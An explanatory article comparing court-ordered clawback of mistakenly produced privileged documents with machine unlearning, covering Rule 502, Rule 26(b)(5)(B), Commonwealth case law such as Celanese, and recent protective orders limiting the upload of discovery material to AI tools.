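# Clawing back privileged documents from AI training data: court orders and machine unlearning compared

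## What a clawback order does

In litigation, a clawback is the recall of a confidential legal document that one side has handed to the other by mistake. The receiving side returns or destroys the document and stops using it, and the court treats the document as though nobody had disclosed it. The procedure depends on having copies that a person can find, count and delete, such as paper, disks and e-mail attachments. Lawyers now also feed the documents they receive to AI systems, some of which learn from what users submit. Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained AI model. Whether it can achieve the same result as a clawback depends first on what a clawback requires.

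### Privilege, discovery and waiver

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side must hand over the relevant documents the other requests. In United States federal courts, Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the limits. As worded in William & Mary's *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*, the rule lets a party obtain "any nonprivileged matter" that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. An opponent may not demand a privileged document, however relevant.

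Two protections can make a document privileged. The older one covers communications between lawyer and client. The Sedona Conference, a research institute that brings judges and litigators together, lists four elements common to most jurisdictions in its 2016 *Commentary on Protection of Privileged ESI* (electronically stored information): a communication, between privileged persons, made and kept in confidence, for the purpose of getting or giving legal assistance. The privilege covers the communication but not the facts behind it, so a manufacturer cannot hide a cracked valve by writing to its lawyer about it. Business advice from a company's in-house lawyer is not privileged.

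The other protection, work product, covers material that a party, its lawyer or someone working for them prepared because they expected litigation. It is weaker in one respect, because an opponent can get factual work product by showing that they substantially need it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. A lawyer's opinions and theories get near-absolute protection. Clawback rules treat the two protections alike, so "privileged document" can refer to material covered by either.

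Waiver is the loss of privilege or work-product protection, usually through disclosure. Lawyer-client privilege generally ends once the communication is shared outside the lawyer-client relationship, while work product loses its protection only when it reaches an adversary or someone likely to pass it to one. Handing a document to the opponent in discovery therefore waives both protections. At common law, the waiver could also extend to other privileged documents on the same subject, which lawyers call subject-matter waiver.

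Until 2008 federal courts disagreed about whether producing a privileged document by accident waived the privilege. A few held that any production waived it, a few held that only a deliberate disclosure could, and most looked at how careful the producing party (the side that handed the document over) had been. In *In re Sealed Case* (1989) the federal appeals court in Washington held that an inadvertent production automatically waived privilege over all communications on the same subject. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008) Judge Paul Grimm found waiver because the defendants had screened their files with a badly designed, untested search after abandoning a non-waiver agreement that the plaintiff was willing to sign. Fear of such rulings made parties spend heavily on checking documents before producing them. In 2007 a Verizon lawyer told the federal rules committee that privilege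 review in a single regulatory investigation had cost more than $7 million.

### Rule 502: when a mistake is not a waiver

Congress responded in September 2008 with Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs how disclosure affects privilege but doesn't change the definition of privilege. Under Rule 502(a), as reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*, a waiver made in a federal case extends to undisclosed documents only if the waiver was intentional, the disclosed and undisclosed documents concern the same subject, and fairness requires a court to consider them together. An accidental disclosure can therefore waive privilege for the disclosed document, but no longer for related documents that weren't disclosed.

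Rule 502(b) decides whether the party loses even that one document. An accidental disclosure in a federal proceeding is no waiver if three conditions all hold:

1. The disclosure was inadvertent.
2. The holder of the privilege took reasonable steps to prevent it.
3. The holder promptly took reasonable steps to rectify the error, including, where it applies, the procedure in Civil Rule 26(b)(5)(B).

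The advisory committee that drafted the rule called this the middle ground, in the explanatory note reprinted in Justia's *Rule 502* (2012). The committee did not set a fixed test for "reasonable". Judges may weigh the precautions taken, the time the holder took to act, the scope of discovery, the extent of the disclosure, overall fairness, the number of documents and the deadline for producing them. A party that screened its files with advanced analytical software may have taken reasonable precautions. It need not review a production again after sending it, but it must follow up any obvious sign that the production contained privileged material.

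The third condition concerns the holder's effort, and its wording does not require that effort to succeed. This matters for a document that has reached an AI model, because removing it completely may be impossible. But an opponent could cite the "extent of disclosure" and argue that a document absorbed into a widely used model has spread further than one kept in a law firm's database.

The producing party bears the burden of proving all this, and the judge has wide discretion over the result. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on the Effective Use of Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) Orders* (2022) urges parties to avoid this inquiry by requesting a Rule 502(d) order. Under that rule, a federal court can order that disclosure connected with the pending case does not waive privilege or work-product protection. The court can issue the order at one party's request or on its own initiative, without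 the other side's consent. The order can protect a producing party even if it took no care to prevent the disclosure.

In *Rajala v. McGuire Woods*, a 2013 decision from Kansas, the plaintiff had produced a DVD without reviewing all of it, because of technical difficulties, and it included privileged documents. The defendant called this a document dump and argued that the plaintiff had not taken reasonable steps. The court had already entered a 502(d) order, and it held that under the order it did not matter whether the plaintiff had taken reasonable steps. Under such an order, the recipient can usually argue only that the document was never privileged.

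A 502(d) order also binds outsiders. If a supplier sues the same company next year in a state court, the supplier cannot argue that the earlier production waived the privilege. The committee thought this essential, since a party will not save money on review if outsiders can exploit its mistakes. But for outsiders, the subsection settles only whether the privilege survived. It does not require an outsider who holds a copy to return or delete it.

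Careful drafting can close only some of the gaps in this protection. Some courts have fallen back on the three conditions of Rule 502(b) when an order covered only "inadvertent" production, so the Sedona model order covers production "whether inadvertent or otherwise" and expressly says that 502(b) does not apply. An order also does not protect a party that sees its document being used and fails to object. The law firm McGuireWoods points to legislative history under which Rule 502 does not affect waiver by acquiescing in an opponent's use. In *Entrata v. Yardi* (2018), a Utah federal court refused a clawback to a party that had let its opponent introduce the document at a deposition, even though a protective order (a court order limiting how documents exchanged in a case may be used) covered disclosure.

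Parties can also agree that a mistaken disclosure will not waive privilege. Under Rule 502(e), such an agreement binds only the parties who signed it, unless a court incorporates it into an order. Without that order, a litigant in another case can still argue waiver.

### Rule 26(b)(5)(B): what the recipient must do

Civil Rule 26(b)(5)(B), adopted in 2006, governs what happens to copies of the produced documents, whether the producing party relies on Rule 502(b) or on a 502(d) order to preserve the privilege. The process begins when the producing party notifies each party that received the information of its privilege claim and the basis for it.

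Once notified, the receiving party must promptly "return, sequester, or destroy" the document and every copy it holds. Sequestering a document means setting it apart so that nobody can read or use it until the dispute is resolved. The recipient chooses among the three options, so a copy may survive as long as it is sequestered. The rule sets no deadline beyond "promptly", though parties can write one into a 502(d) order.

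The receiving party must also not use or disclose the information until the claim is resolved. Because this ban covers "the information" and not just the file, a lawyer who returns every page but then builds a cross-examination on its contents has broken the rule.

If the recipient passed the information on before the notice came, it must take reasonable steps to get it back. This is the only part of the rule that affects anyone outside the lawsuit, and it does so indirectly, because the rule imposes duties only on "a party". The AI provider, the company that runs the system to which the recipient submitted the document, is normally not a party, so it has no duties under the rule.

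A recipient that disputes the claim may promptly present the information to the court under seal (closed to the public) and ask for a ruling. Some judges consider this necessary because a court can hardly rule on a document without seeing it. The advisory committee warned in 2006 that the recipient may use the contents for this purpose only as far as privilege law and professional ethics allow. Some producing parties would rather get the document back and argue from a written description.

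Finally, the producing party must preserve the information until the claim is resolved. If the recipient has destroyed its copies and the original then disappears, the judge has nothing to examine, and a recipient with a valid waiver argument loses its evidence. Preservation also matters for AI, because testing a model for traces of a document requires the document's exact text.

These duties do not resolve the privilege dispute. As the Sedona Conference's 2016 commentary notes, the committee left open whether the production had waived the privilege. The rule preserves the parties' positions until a court decides that question.

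### England and Australia

English law gives less protection to the party that made the mistake. Under Civil Procedure Rule 31.20, someone who has inspected a privileged document through the other side's inadvertence may use it "only with the permission of the court", but judges still follow older case law, which the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Al Fayed & Ors v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2002) gathered into ten principles. A solicitor who receives documents owes the other side no duty of care and may generally assume that the other side has chosen to waive privilege. After inspection, it is usually too late to object. The court may still intervene if someone obtained inspection by fraud, or if the mistake was obvious to the receiving solicitor or would have been obvious to a reasonable solicitor in the same position.

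The police in *Al Fayed* mistakenly sent the claimants' solicitors two opinions by a barrister, Orlando Pownall, and did not notice for almost three months. The trial judge ordered their return. The Court of Appeal reversed him because a reasonable solicitor could have thought that the police wanted the whole picture before the court, so the claimants could keep the opinions and use them. In 2014 the same court ruled on the issue again, in litigation against the Serious Fraud Office. Brick Court Chambers' *Tchenguiz* (2014) reports its holding that the mistake in disclosing the document must be obvious, and that it is not enough for the document to be obviously privileged. The judgment in *Belhaj v DPP* (2018), published by The National Archives, describes the case law as "not entirely reflective" of the written rule, Rule 31.20, but still applies *Al Fayed*. For privileged documents that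 leak outside the litigation process, HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal finds privilege waived mistake not obvious* (2014) gives the opposite starting point: a court will normally intervene unless the document has entered the public domain.

Australia's highest court declined to follow the English approach in *Expense Reduction Analysts Group Pty Ltd v Armstrong Strategic Management and Marketing* (2013). Reviewers had coded about 60,000 documents in a database whose privilege field defaulted to "No". The thirteen privileged documents still in dispute when the case reached a judge had been disclosed because reviewers left that field unchanged. The recipients' lawyers accepted that there had been a mistake but refused to return the documents, arguing that privilege had been waived. After a three-day hearing and an appeal, the High Court thought the dispute should never have happened. Waiver requires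 conduct inconsistent with keeping the document confidential, and a clerical mistake does not meet that test if the party corrects it promptly. A court should ordinarily let the party correct the mistake and order the document's return, unless the party has delayed or the order would be unfair to the recipient.

The court's order covered the four documents that the trial judge had left with the recipients. Within seven days, the recipients had to hand over all paper copies, return any disk containing the documents, delete every electronic copy and confirm in writing that they had done so. The court saw no need to add a ban on further use. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Express law No. 201*, the producing party usually asks for undertakings not to use what the recipient learned from the documents, as well as for the documents themselves.

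### Five effects, of two kinds

Under the federal rules, a successful clawback has five effects. Some change the document's legal status, and others require someone to move, lock up or delete something.

| Effect | Where it comes from | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| No waiver | Rule 502(b), or an order under 502(d) | Legal status |
| Copies returned, sequestered or destroyed | Rule 26(b)(5)(B) | Change in the world |
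| No further use or disclosure | Rule 26(b)(5)(B) | Legal status: a ban that conduct must then match |
| Onward copies retrieved | Rule 26(b)(5)(B), as far as reasonable steps allow | Change in the world |
| Dispute decided under seal | Rule 26(b)(5)(B) | Legal status: the court limits who may see the evidence |

Unlearning changes a computer file, so it cannot restore a privilege that a court has found waived. Under a 502(d) order, a document stays privileged even if a model can reproduce it. Unlearning therefore has to be judged mainly against a clawback order's requirements to return or destroy copies and retrieve them from third parties.

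The ban on use does not fit neatly into either of the two kinds. A person has to decide to break it when the document is on paper, but a model that has learned from the document may draw on it in an answer without anyone deciding that it should. A promise not to use the document therefore gives less protection unless something in the system has also changed.

The legal fiction also does not fully match the facts. The Sedona Conference conceded in its 2022 commentary that returning a document does not make an adversary forget its contents, and in serious cases courts have removed lawyers who read too much. A fair comparison therefore holds unlearning to the standard that clawbacks meet in practice, which is less than complete forgetting.

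### What an AI system takes in

In *A.I. Protective Orders Are Becoming Routine* (April 2026), Michael Berman, a lawyer who teaches at the University of Baltimore, imagines parties who have obtained a Rule 502 order and a clawback provision but have set no limit on the use of AI. The producing party accidentally sends a privileged document, and the opponent uploads it to its AI. Berman asks how the opponent can stop using the document and "return, sequester, or destroy" it when the producing party claws it back. He leaves the question open. The answer depends on where in the system the document went, and there are three main possibilities.

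One is the model itself. A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behavior depends on its weights, a set of numbers that runs to many billions in a large model. Training sets those numbers. Software first cuts each document into tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. At each token the model assigns a probability to everything that might come next. The training program then compares the prediction with the token that did come next and computes an error, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7; a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. For every weight, the program works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and moves it a little in that direction:

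new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error for that weight

A two-page document yields more than a thousand of these predictions. The program averages the slopes over a batch of text from many sources, so the document's effect on the weights is mixed with that of other texts, and each later adjustment starts from the values that earlier ones left. The text is no longer needed after training. No particular weight belongs to the document, and there is no entry to delete. Yet the model can sometimes reproduce all or a long part of a training text, which researchers call memorization. This is more likely when the text is repeated in the training data. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, known as checkpoints, so one document's influence may remain in several files.

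A shared model is a single model that serves many customers and may train on what they submit. An adapter confines the learning to a small set of extra weights, which the system adds to the frozen main weights when it answers. In a common design, a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, about 16.8 million numbers, stays unchanged. Training fills in two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product the system adds to the large one. Together the thin grids contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many as the original grid. Training still mixes the effects of different documents, but in a separate file that its owner can detach.

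A retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents kept outside the model's weights. Storing a document there does not train the model on it. When a user asks a question, the system searches for the most relevant passages and copies them into the model's input along with the question, and the model uses them to answer. Each document remains a file with a name and a location. If an administrator deletes the file and the search index built from it, later searches will not find it, although earlier answers and logs may still contain parts of it.

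### One memo, three systems

A hypothetical contract dispute illustrates these differences. A company produces 400,000 documents and mistakenly includes a two-page memo in which its outside lawyers advise that its main defense is weak and recommend settling for any sum below $3 million. The court has entered a 502(d) order in the Sedona form, so the production itself does not waive privilege. No order restricts the use of AI, though courts now often include such limits in protective orders. The opponent submits the whole production to an AI system. Three weeks later, the company discovers the mistake and sends a clawback notice under Rule 26(b)(5)(B).

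In version A, the opponent used a private tool, one whose provider has promised by contract not to train shared models on what customers submit. The tool keeps the production in a retrieval store, where the memo is one of 400,000 items and can be looked up by name. Sequestering the memo means blocking access to it and to whatever the system derived from it.

In version B, the opponent had an adapter trained on the production so that the model would know the case's vocabulary and people. The memo's effect on the adapter's weights is now mixed with that of 399,999 other documents. The opponent can delete the adapter, but it would also lose what the system learned from all the documents it was entitled to keep. Deleting only the original memo file would leave the adapter unchanged.

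In version C, one of the opponent's lawyers pasted documents into a consumer service that trains a shared model on its users' conversations. If the memo has been used in training, it has influenced the weights of a model that the opponent does not own and cannot inspect. Millions of people with no connection to the case use that model, and its provider is not a party to the lawsuit. Even if the opponent returns every copy it has, it may still be unable to tell the court whether the model has learned the $3 million figure.

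## What courts do once someone has read the document

Rule 26(b)(5)(B) forbids a lawyer to use what she remembers of a returned document, but the other side can't tell why she asks a particular question or makes an offer. Courts faced this problem long before AI. Depending on the case, they have accepted evidence that the reader will not use the information, removed the reader from the case, or made the reader's side prove that its evidence came from another source.

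### Celanese: when deletion was not enough

The fullest treatment is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Celanese Canada Inc. v. Murray Demolition Corp* (2006). Celanese, a chemical company, suspected that Canadian Bearings and others were using the demolition of its Edmonton plant as cover to copy its technology for a plant in Iran. In June 2003 a judge granted Celanese an Anton Piller order, which allows a private party to search an opponent's premises without warning so that evidence doesn't disappear. The order contained no procedure for privileged documents.

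An accounting firm carried out the search over 18 hours while an independent lawyer supervised. It copied about 1,400 electronic files, which nobody had properly screened for privilege, and put the copies in a sealed envelope. The supervisor and one of Canadian Bearings' lawyers initialled the seal. Nobody made the complete list of seized files that the order required.

Two days after the search, a lawyer from Cassels Brock, Celanese's Canadian law firm, opened the envelope without the other side's consent and had the contents copied. Another copy went to Kasowitz, Celanese's American firm, where a lawyer sorted the files into "Relevant, Irrelevant, Proprietary, and Hot". He moved e-mails to and from Canadian Bearings' lawyers into a separate folder, but later found more privileged documents among the files marked relevant. In July, Canadian Bearings' lawyers sent a list of about 82 privileged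 documents, demanded their return and asked who might have read them. The firms eventually answered that they had deleted the documents. Thirty people at the two firms could have opened them in the two or three weeks before that.

Canadian Bearings asked to have both firms removed. The lower courts disagreed about who had to prove what, and the Ontario Court of Appeal required Canadian Bearings to show a real risk that the firms would use the information against it. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and required the firms to show that there was "no real risk" of such use.

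Justice Ian Binnie gave three reasons for putting the burden on the searching side. Celanese's lawyers knew what they had looked at and Canadian Bearings' lawyers did not, so Canadian Bearings could prove harm only by revealing the secrets it wanted to protect. The burden would also encourage lawyers to avoid reading privileged material. Finally, it would be unfair to search a company by surprise, expose its confidences and then make it fix a problem that the searchers' carelessness had created.

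The firms could in principle have met this burden, because some privileged documents are harmless, such as a lawyer's letter that only encloses a draft of a contract that is now public. But the firms could not identify what they had read. If they had done so, a judge could have assessed it and heard Canadian Bearings explain the danger in the firms' absence.

The court weighed six factors in deciding whether anything short of removal would solve the problem:

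1. **How the documents arrived.** The firms had not set out to get privileged material, but they could have avoided getting it.
2. **What the firms did once they saw that the documents might be privileged.** Cassels Brock had ignored the initials on the seal, and later declined to return the documents.
3. **How much they read.** Both firms denied any "substantive review". The court asked how anyone could label a document "Hot" without reading it.
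4. **What the documents contained, and how damaging it was.** The court could not tell, because the firms had not identified what they had opened.
5. **The stage of the case.** The lawsuit was less than a month old when Canadian Bearings raised the issue, so Celanese could still change lawyers without a devastating loss.
6. **Whether a firewall or other precaution could prevent harm.** The firms had no adequate firewall in place before the damage occurred.

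The court also said Kasowitz should have filed an affidavit, a sworn written statement, from the lawyer in charge of the matter. It should have confirmed the deletion and stated that only the lawyer who sorted the files had seen the information before then. Because the matter was so sensitive, the court and the defendant were entitled to "the best available evidence". A general assurance would not have been enough even under oath, because it amounts to a lawyer saying "trust me". The firms needed to show what they had seized, what they had seen, who had seen it and what they had done to contain the disclosure. A firm has to start that record before anyone reads the files, because deleting them afterwards does not show who opened them.

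The court removed Cassels Brock from the case. It barred Kasowitz from advising Celanese on related litigation in Canada, but not elsewhere. Kasowitz also had to file an affidavit satisfying the judge managing the case that it had adequate firewalls and had returned or destroyed the documents. The court was therefore willing to rely on specific sworn statements about deletion, but only if it also kept the readers out of the Canadian litigation.

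It is less clear how far this burden applies to ordinary mistakes in discovery, because the Supreme Court put great weight on the surprise search. York University's *Anton Piller Orders and Privileged Documents* notes that an Ontario court soon applied the ruling to a case with no such search, and warns that removing an opponent's lawyers would become relatively easy if other courts did the same.

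### Separating people, not memories

*Celanese* took its basic test from the Supreme Court of Canada's *MacDonald Estate v. Martin* (1990). A junior lawyer had worked on Martin's case and heard many of his confidences, then joined the firm that was acting against him. The traditional English test was whether harm was probable. Justice John Sopinka thought that test was too weak, because it is usually impossible to prove or disprove that a lawyer has used confidential information. He asked instead whether a reasonably informed member of the public would be satisfied that it would not be used.

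A lawyer who has relevant confidential information from a former client cannot act against that client, whatever she promises. Courts presume that her colleagues at a new firm have learned it too, but the firm can rebut that presumption with clear and convincing evidence that it took all reasonable measures to prevent disclosure.

Lawyers call such measures screening. The firm keeps the lawyer away from the case and from the people working on it. The majority doubted that courts would accept screening until the profession's governing bodies had approved rules for it. Martin's opponent lost its law firm because the affidavits described no steps an outsider could verify. Three of the seven judges would have disqualified the firm whatever precautions it had taken, because colleagues have many chances to talk privately.

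Screening thus separates one person from another. The court did not accept that a lawyer could screen herself from her own memory.

### Disqualified in California, allowed to stay in New Brunswick

American courts also remove lawyers from a case when they have learned too much from the other side's privileged documents. Under the California Supreme Court's *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007), a lawyer who accidentally receives a privileged document may read only enough to see that it is privileged, and must then notify the other side immediately. According to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer Had Duty to Return Opponent's Notes, Court Rules*, the plaintiffs' lawyer Raymond Johnson had copied, distributed and used notes of an opposing lawyer's meeting with expert witnesses.

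The trial judge found that Johnson had secretly used the notes to get as much advantage as he could. As the California Supreme Court recounts, the judge thought orders restricting the evidence at trial could not "unring" the bell. He disqualified the plaintiffs' lawyers, and also their expert witnesses because Johnson had gone through the notes with them. The higher courts upheld his order.

A firm can also acquire this knowledge by hiring someone who has it. In *Meza v. H. Muehlstein & Co.*, No. B201427 (2009, FindLaw), a California appeals court upheld the disqualification of a plaintiff's firm that had hired a former defense lawyer who had received work product in the same case. But a later California court, citing the California Supreme Court, said that judges may not disqualify a lawyer simply as a punishment.

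The New Brunswick Court of Appeal refused to remove Canada Post's lawyer from the case in *Euclide Cormier Plumbing and Heating Inc. et al. v. Canada Post Corporation* (2008). Canada Post was suing a plumbing company over an oil leak at a post office. In October 2006, lawyers for the company and its insurer mistakenly produced a statement by one of the plumbing company's employees. Canada Post's lawyer had read it by the time they told him it was privileged. He replied that "we cannot unlearn knowledge we already possess". He and his client later destroyed their copies, but they kept their notes and refused to accept any limit on using what they had learned.

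The judge ordered the notes destroyed and barred any use of the documents, but let the lawyer stay on the case and left Canada Post free to prove the underlying facts by other means. The Court of Appeal agreed. The statement probably described only what the employee had seen, and Canada Post was entitled to ask about those facts in discovery, so the mistake had probably only given it the information sooner. The judge also thought it unfair to make Canada Post suffer for the other side's error. Removing the lawyer would not have solved the problem, because Canada Post itself knew what the statement said.

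This reasoning would not help the opponent in the hypothetical contract dispute, because the opponent could not obtain the lawyers' settlement advice by questioning a witness.

### Proving an independent source

American criminal law is stricter about knowledge that prosecutors should not use. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed the government to force witnesses to testify despite the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, as long as prosecutors do not use the testimony, or anything they derive from it, against the witness. If they later charge the witness, they must prove that all their evidence came from legitimate sources wholly independent of the testimony. Denying that they used it is not enough. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that only the government knows how it found its evidence.

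The prosecution of Oliver North, a former White House aide, showed how hard the burden can be to meet. North testified before Congress on national television in 1987 under a grant of immunity. Prosecutors avoided the broadcasts, and they sealed records of the evidence they already had. A federal appeals court still set aside his convictions in 1990, because witnesses at his trial had followed the testimony and the trial judge had not adequately examined whether it had influenced what they said. The sealed records could show what the prosecutors had known beforehand, but not whether a witness's account had changed since.

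*Kastigar* does not govern civil clawbacks, and federal courts disagree about whether its burden applies when prosecutors see lawyer-client communications. Prosecutors often try to avoid the question with a filter team of government lawyers and agents who take no other part in the case. The team reads seized files first and passes on only what it considers unprivileged. Critics object that this leaves the government to police itself. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Richmond rejected a filter team for files seized from a Baltimore law firm, partly because deciding what is privileged is a judge's job.

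### A model as the reader

*Celanese*, *MacDonald Estate* and *Kastigar* all put the burden on the side that received the protected information, mainly because that side knows what happened to it. *Euclide Cormier* shows that a court may be more lenient when the other side caused the mistake. Courts give much more weight to records made at the time and precautions that an outsider can check than to promises. They tend to remove a person who has exploited the information, or whose knowledge they cannot measure, and to accept lesser measures when the information was available anyway.

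A model is in some ways easier to examine than a lawyer. Its provider can give a copy to an expert, who can ask the same question thousands of times and measure the probability the model gives to each word of the memo. These tests don't change the model's weights unless someone trains it on the results, whereas asking a lawyer about the memo would refresh her memory. Sopinka's premise that use is impossible to prove or disprove is therefore weaker for a model, although a model that can't recite the memo may still have learned from it.

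Copies also let an expert compare a model from before it was trained on the document with one from after. This was impossible with the witnesses in North's trial, and it is impossible with a lawyer who has already read the document. Suppose the opponent uses the shared model from version C to plan its negotiations and gets advice to hold out for just under $3 million. If the provider has kept a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the memo, an expert can give both versions the same instructions many times and count how often each produces that figure. Any difference would need careful interpretation, because the newer version was also trained on other texts that might explain it.

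The provider could also restore the old checkpoint. This would undo the memo's effect on the weights more completely than any court order can undo its effect on a lawyer who has read it, but the model would lose everything it had learned since that checkpoint.

Screening works for some AI systems but not others. The opponent can detach the adapter in version B, much as a firm can keep a newly hired lawyer away from the case. The shared model in version C is more like the junior lawyer in *MacDonald Estate*, whom no screen could separate from what she knew.

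A model also cannot give an undertaking, the formal promise to a court that many orders to lawyers depend on. It can produce the words, but it has no license to lose and a judge can't punish it for contempt. The people who control the model have to give the undertaking instead. The opponent can promise not to ask about the memo, and the provider can promise to restrict access or block certain answers. These promises are useful only if those people can control what the model does.

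The *Celanese* question of how much someone has read is harder to answer when software does the reading. In version A, the private tool processed all 400,000 documents, but perhaps no person opened the memo. If the tool keeps complete logs, they can show whether it ever retrieved the memo and who saw the answer. The firms in *Celanese* had no comparable record. Logs showing that nobody received anything from the memo would be strong evidence of "no real risk". But if the tool labeled the memo "hot" and a lawyer read a two-line summary, changing the AI system won't affect what she knows. The same is true if the lawyer in version C read the memo before pasting it into the consumer service. A court might then have to consider removing the lawyer from the case, even if the provider could erase every trace of the memo from the model.

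Removing a lawyer mainly affects one client, but withdrawing a shared model could affect millions of people who have never heard of the case. The order against Kasowitz, which kept the firm out of the Canadian litigation but let it continue its other work, suggests a narrower remedy. A court could similarly bar the opponent from using the model in the lawsuit while leaving it available to everyone else. That would reduce the risk to the company in this case, but a supplier with its own claim against the company could still ask the model how strong the company's defense is.

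## Orders that keep discovery documents out of AI training

The company in the memo example might have avoided version C with one more paragraph in its protective order. Rule 26(c)(1) lets a federal court issue such an order for good cause, and since mid-2025 judges have used these orders to limit which AI systems a recipient may submit an opponent's documents to. The limits bind the recipient but normally not the AI provider. The federal district court in Kansas tells lawyers in its *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders for the District of Kansas* that an order must not claim to bind non-parties, though a non-party may sign a form agreeing to it. Courts therefore restrict providers indirectly, by allowing the recipient to use only tools whose providers have accepted certain terms.

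### From banning AI to banning training

The simplest clause bans putting confidential documents into AI tools. In *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* (July 2025), a Minnesota federal court barred the parties from disclosing confidential data to any generative AI platform. Bush (2026) points out in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language* that a litigant can hardly break such a rule unknowingly. But the rule also excludes secure tools that may protect data better than most human contractors.

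The October 2025 order in *Warner v. Gilbarco* took the same approach. Sohyon Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing for race discrimination in Michigan, and the defendants were reluctant to give her certain personnel records because she might upload them to an AI platform. The court amended the protective order to bar anyone from uploading documents marked confidential to any AI platform. It gave its reasons at the hearing, not in the written decision. Berman (2025), in *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)*, thought such a broad ban was very likely justified on those facts but too strict for tools that protect confidentiality.

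Two 2025 protective orders in criminal cases in western Washington instead barred any AI tool in which someone who had not agreed to the order would retain rights in the data. Few commercial providers will agree to be bound by an order in a customer's case, as Bush notes, so this restriction can come close to a ban.

The parties in *Stansfield v. IBM* (Nevada, April 2026) agreed to a clause about AI training. It allows public tools only if they can be configured not to train the underlying model on the documents, and it limits AI support for the litigation to secure, private tools that don't use the documents for retraining. The clause, as Berman quotes it, doesn't include a right to deletion, require certification or oblige a party to tell the other side which tool it has chosen.

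In *Litton v. Roblox* (California, May 2026), a group of 28 related cases about harm from video games, Judge Peter Kang rejected the defendants' proposed AI amendments to his court's model protective order because his own standing order already dealt with AI. The standing order requires lawyers and parties to obey any protective order when they use AI, and to keep records that can prove they did, such as every prompt they submit. eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* (2026) questioned this reasoning, since the standing order refers lawyers back to the protective order, which the defendants wanted to change because it did not protect them. The judge left the defendants free to ask again in the next phase of discovery. His record-keeping rule would still help after a mistaken production, because a log of prompts can show whether a memo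 went into a particular AI system.

### *Jeffries v. Harcros*: is clawback impossible?

Judges rarely have to explain a clause that the parties agree on, but the parties disagreed in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas decided in March 2026. People living within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City, Kansas, were suing companies that had owned and run it, claiming that its emissions had made them ill.

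The court had already restricted the use of AI on confidential documents. A party had to tell the others which tool it meant to use and give them a chance to object. It had to use the tool in a secure environment and delete the documents when the case ended. It could use the documents to train a tool only if that tool was used solely for this lawsuit, and it had to destroy the information that had gone into that training.

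The defendants asked the court to extend these rules to everything produced in discovery. As they pointed out, a company that hands over a privileged memo by mistake may not have marked it confidential, so a clause limited to marked documents would not cover it. They also argued that it is "practically impossible" to claw back a document from an open tool, meaning one developed using what people submit to it, once the document has been used for training.

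The plaintiffs called these fears speculative. They noted that the defendants had filed no affidavit from a cybersecurity expert. They also said that submitting a document to an open tool did no more harm than posting it on a website, which the existing order allowed for nonconfidential documents.

Judge Angel Mitchell sided with the defendants. She wrote that the plaintiffs "never directly address" the argument that clawback from an open tool is impossible in practice. She rejected the website comparison because AI tools could make information public on a new scale and nobody could effectively claw it back. She also relied on the defendants' place in a critical industry and on possible breaches of privacy law. The plaintiffs had not quantified the cost of using closed tools, and their free-speech objection failed because they could still publish nonconfidential documents. She expected the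 restriction to lead to fuller disclosure, since parties who fear that their files will end up in a public tool may produce less and redact more.

She should have given the website comparison more weight. AI developers collect text from public web pages, so the plaintiffs are still free to post a nonconfidential document online, where a model may learn from it, as long as they don't submit it to a model themselves.

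Her acceptance that removal is impossible is also limited evidence about the technology. She was deciding only whether there was good cause for a precaution, under a standard she called "highly flexible", and the losing side had not answered the technical argument. Two months later an Illinois federal court repeated the idea in a criminal case, *U.S. v. Hoskins*. EDRM's *Unicorn Rejects A.I. Protective/Confidentiality Order* (2026) quotes that court's order, which refers to "the practical inability to claw back or delete data" after a model has absorbed it. The parties had agreed to the order, so nobody tested the statement there either. A provider that later offers expert evidence of removal would be raising a question that neither court examined.

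The three versions of the memo example show where the claim holds:

- **Version A, the private tool with a retrieval store.** The claim is wrong here, because an administrator can find the memo and delete it.
- **Version B, the adapter.** The claim is true of the memo alone, but the opponent can delete the whole adapter. The first *Jeffries* order allowed training of this kind for a single case. Bush reads it as requiring the party to destroy the trained model at the end, and warns that this may be impractical if the tool has mixed in data from other matters.
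- **Version C, the consumer service.** The claim is strongest here, but it depends on timing. Until the provider uses the conversation in training, the memo is only stored text, which the provider can delete. After training, deleting the conversation leaves the weights as they are.

A lawyer therefore needs to know whether and when the provider trains on submissions. Five days after *Jeffries*, Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell wrote in *Morgan v. V2X* that widely available systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect user data for training and other purposes. She cited no provider's terms, and the statement cannot be true of every account. The *Stansfield* clause assumes that users can configure some public tools not to train on their data, and the parties in a New York case, *Orechovesky v. BNY*, approved the business editions of Gemini on condition that those editions did not train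 on the documents. Whether a tool is "open" or "closed" thus depends on the account and its settings as much as on the product. The useful evidence is the contract and settings in force on the day of the upload and the date of the next training run that could have used the text.

### *Morgan v. V2X*: a clause written by the judge

In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), another employee without a lawyer, Archie Morgan, was suing V2X for discrimination and retaliation in the federal district court in Colorado. Both sides appeared to be using AI. They agreed that the protective order should address its use but proposed different wording.

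Morgan wanted to allow any tool in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" whose terms of service did not permit training on the documents or review by the provider's staff. Judge Braswell thought this dealt mainly with security breaches and didn't adequately address what AI providers do with data. V2X's draft banned training and required a way to delete the documents, but she found it over-engineered and apparently written to match V2X's own contracts with AI providers.

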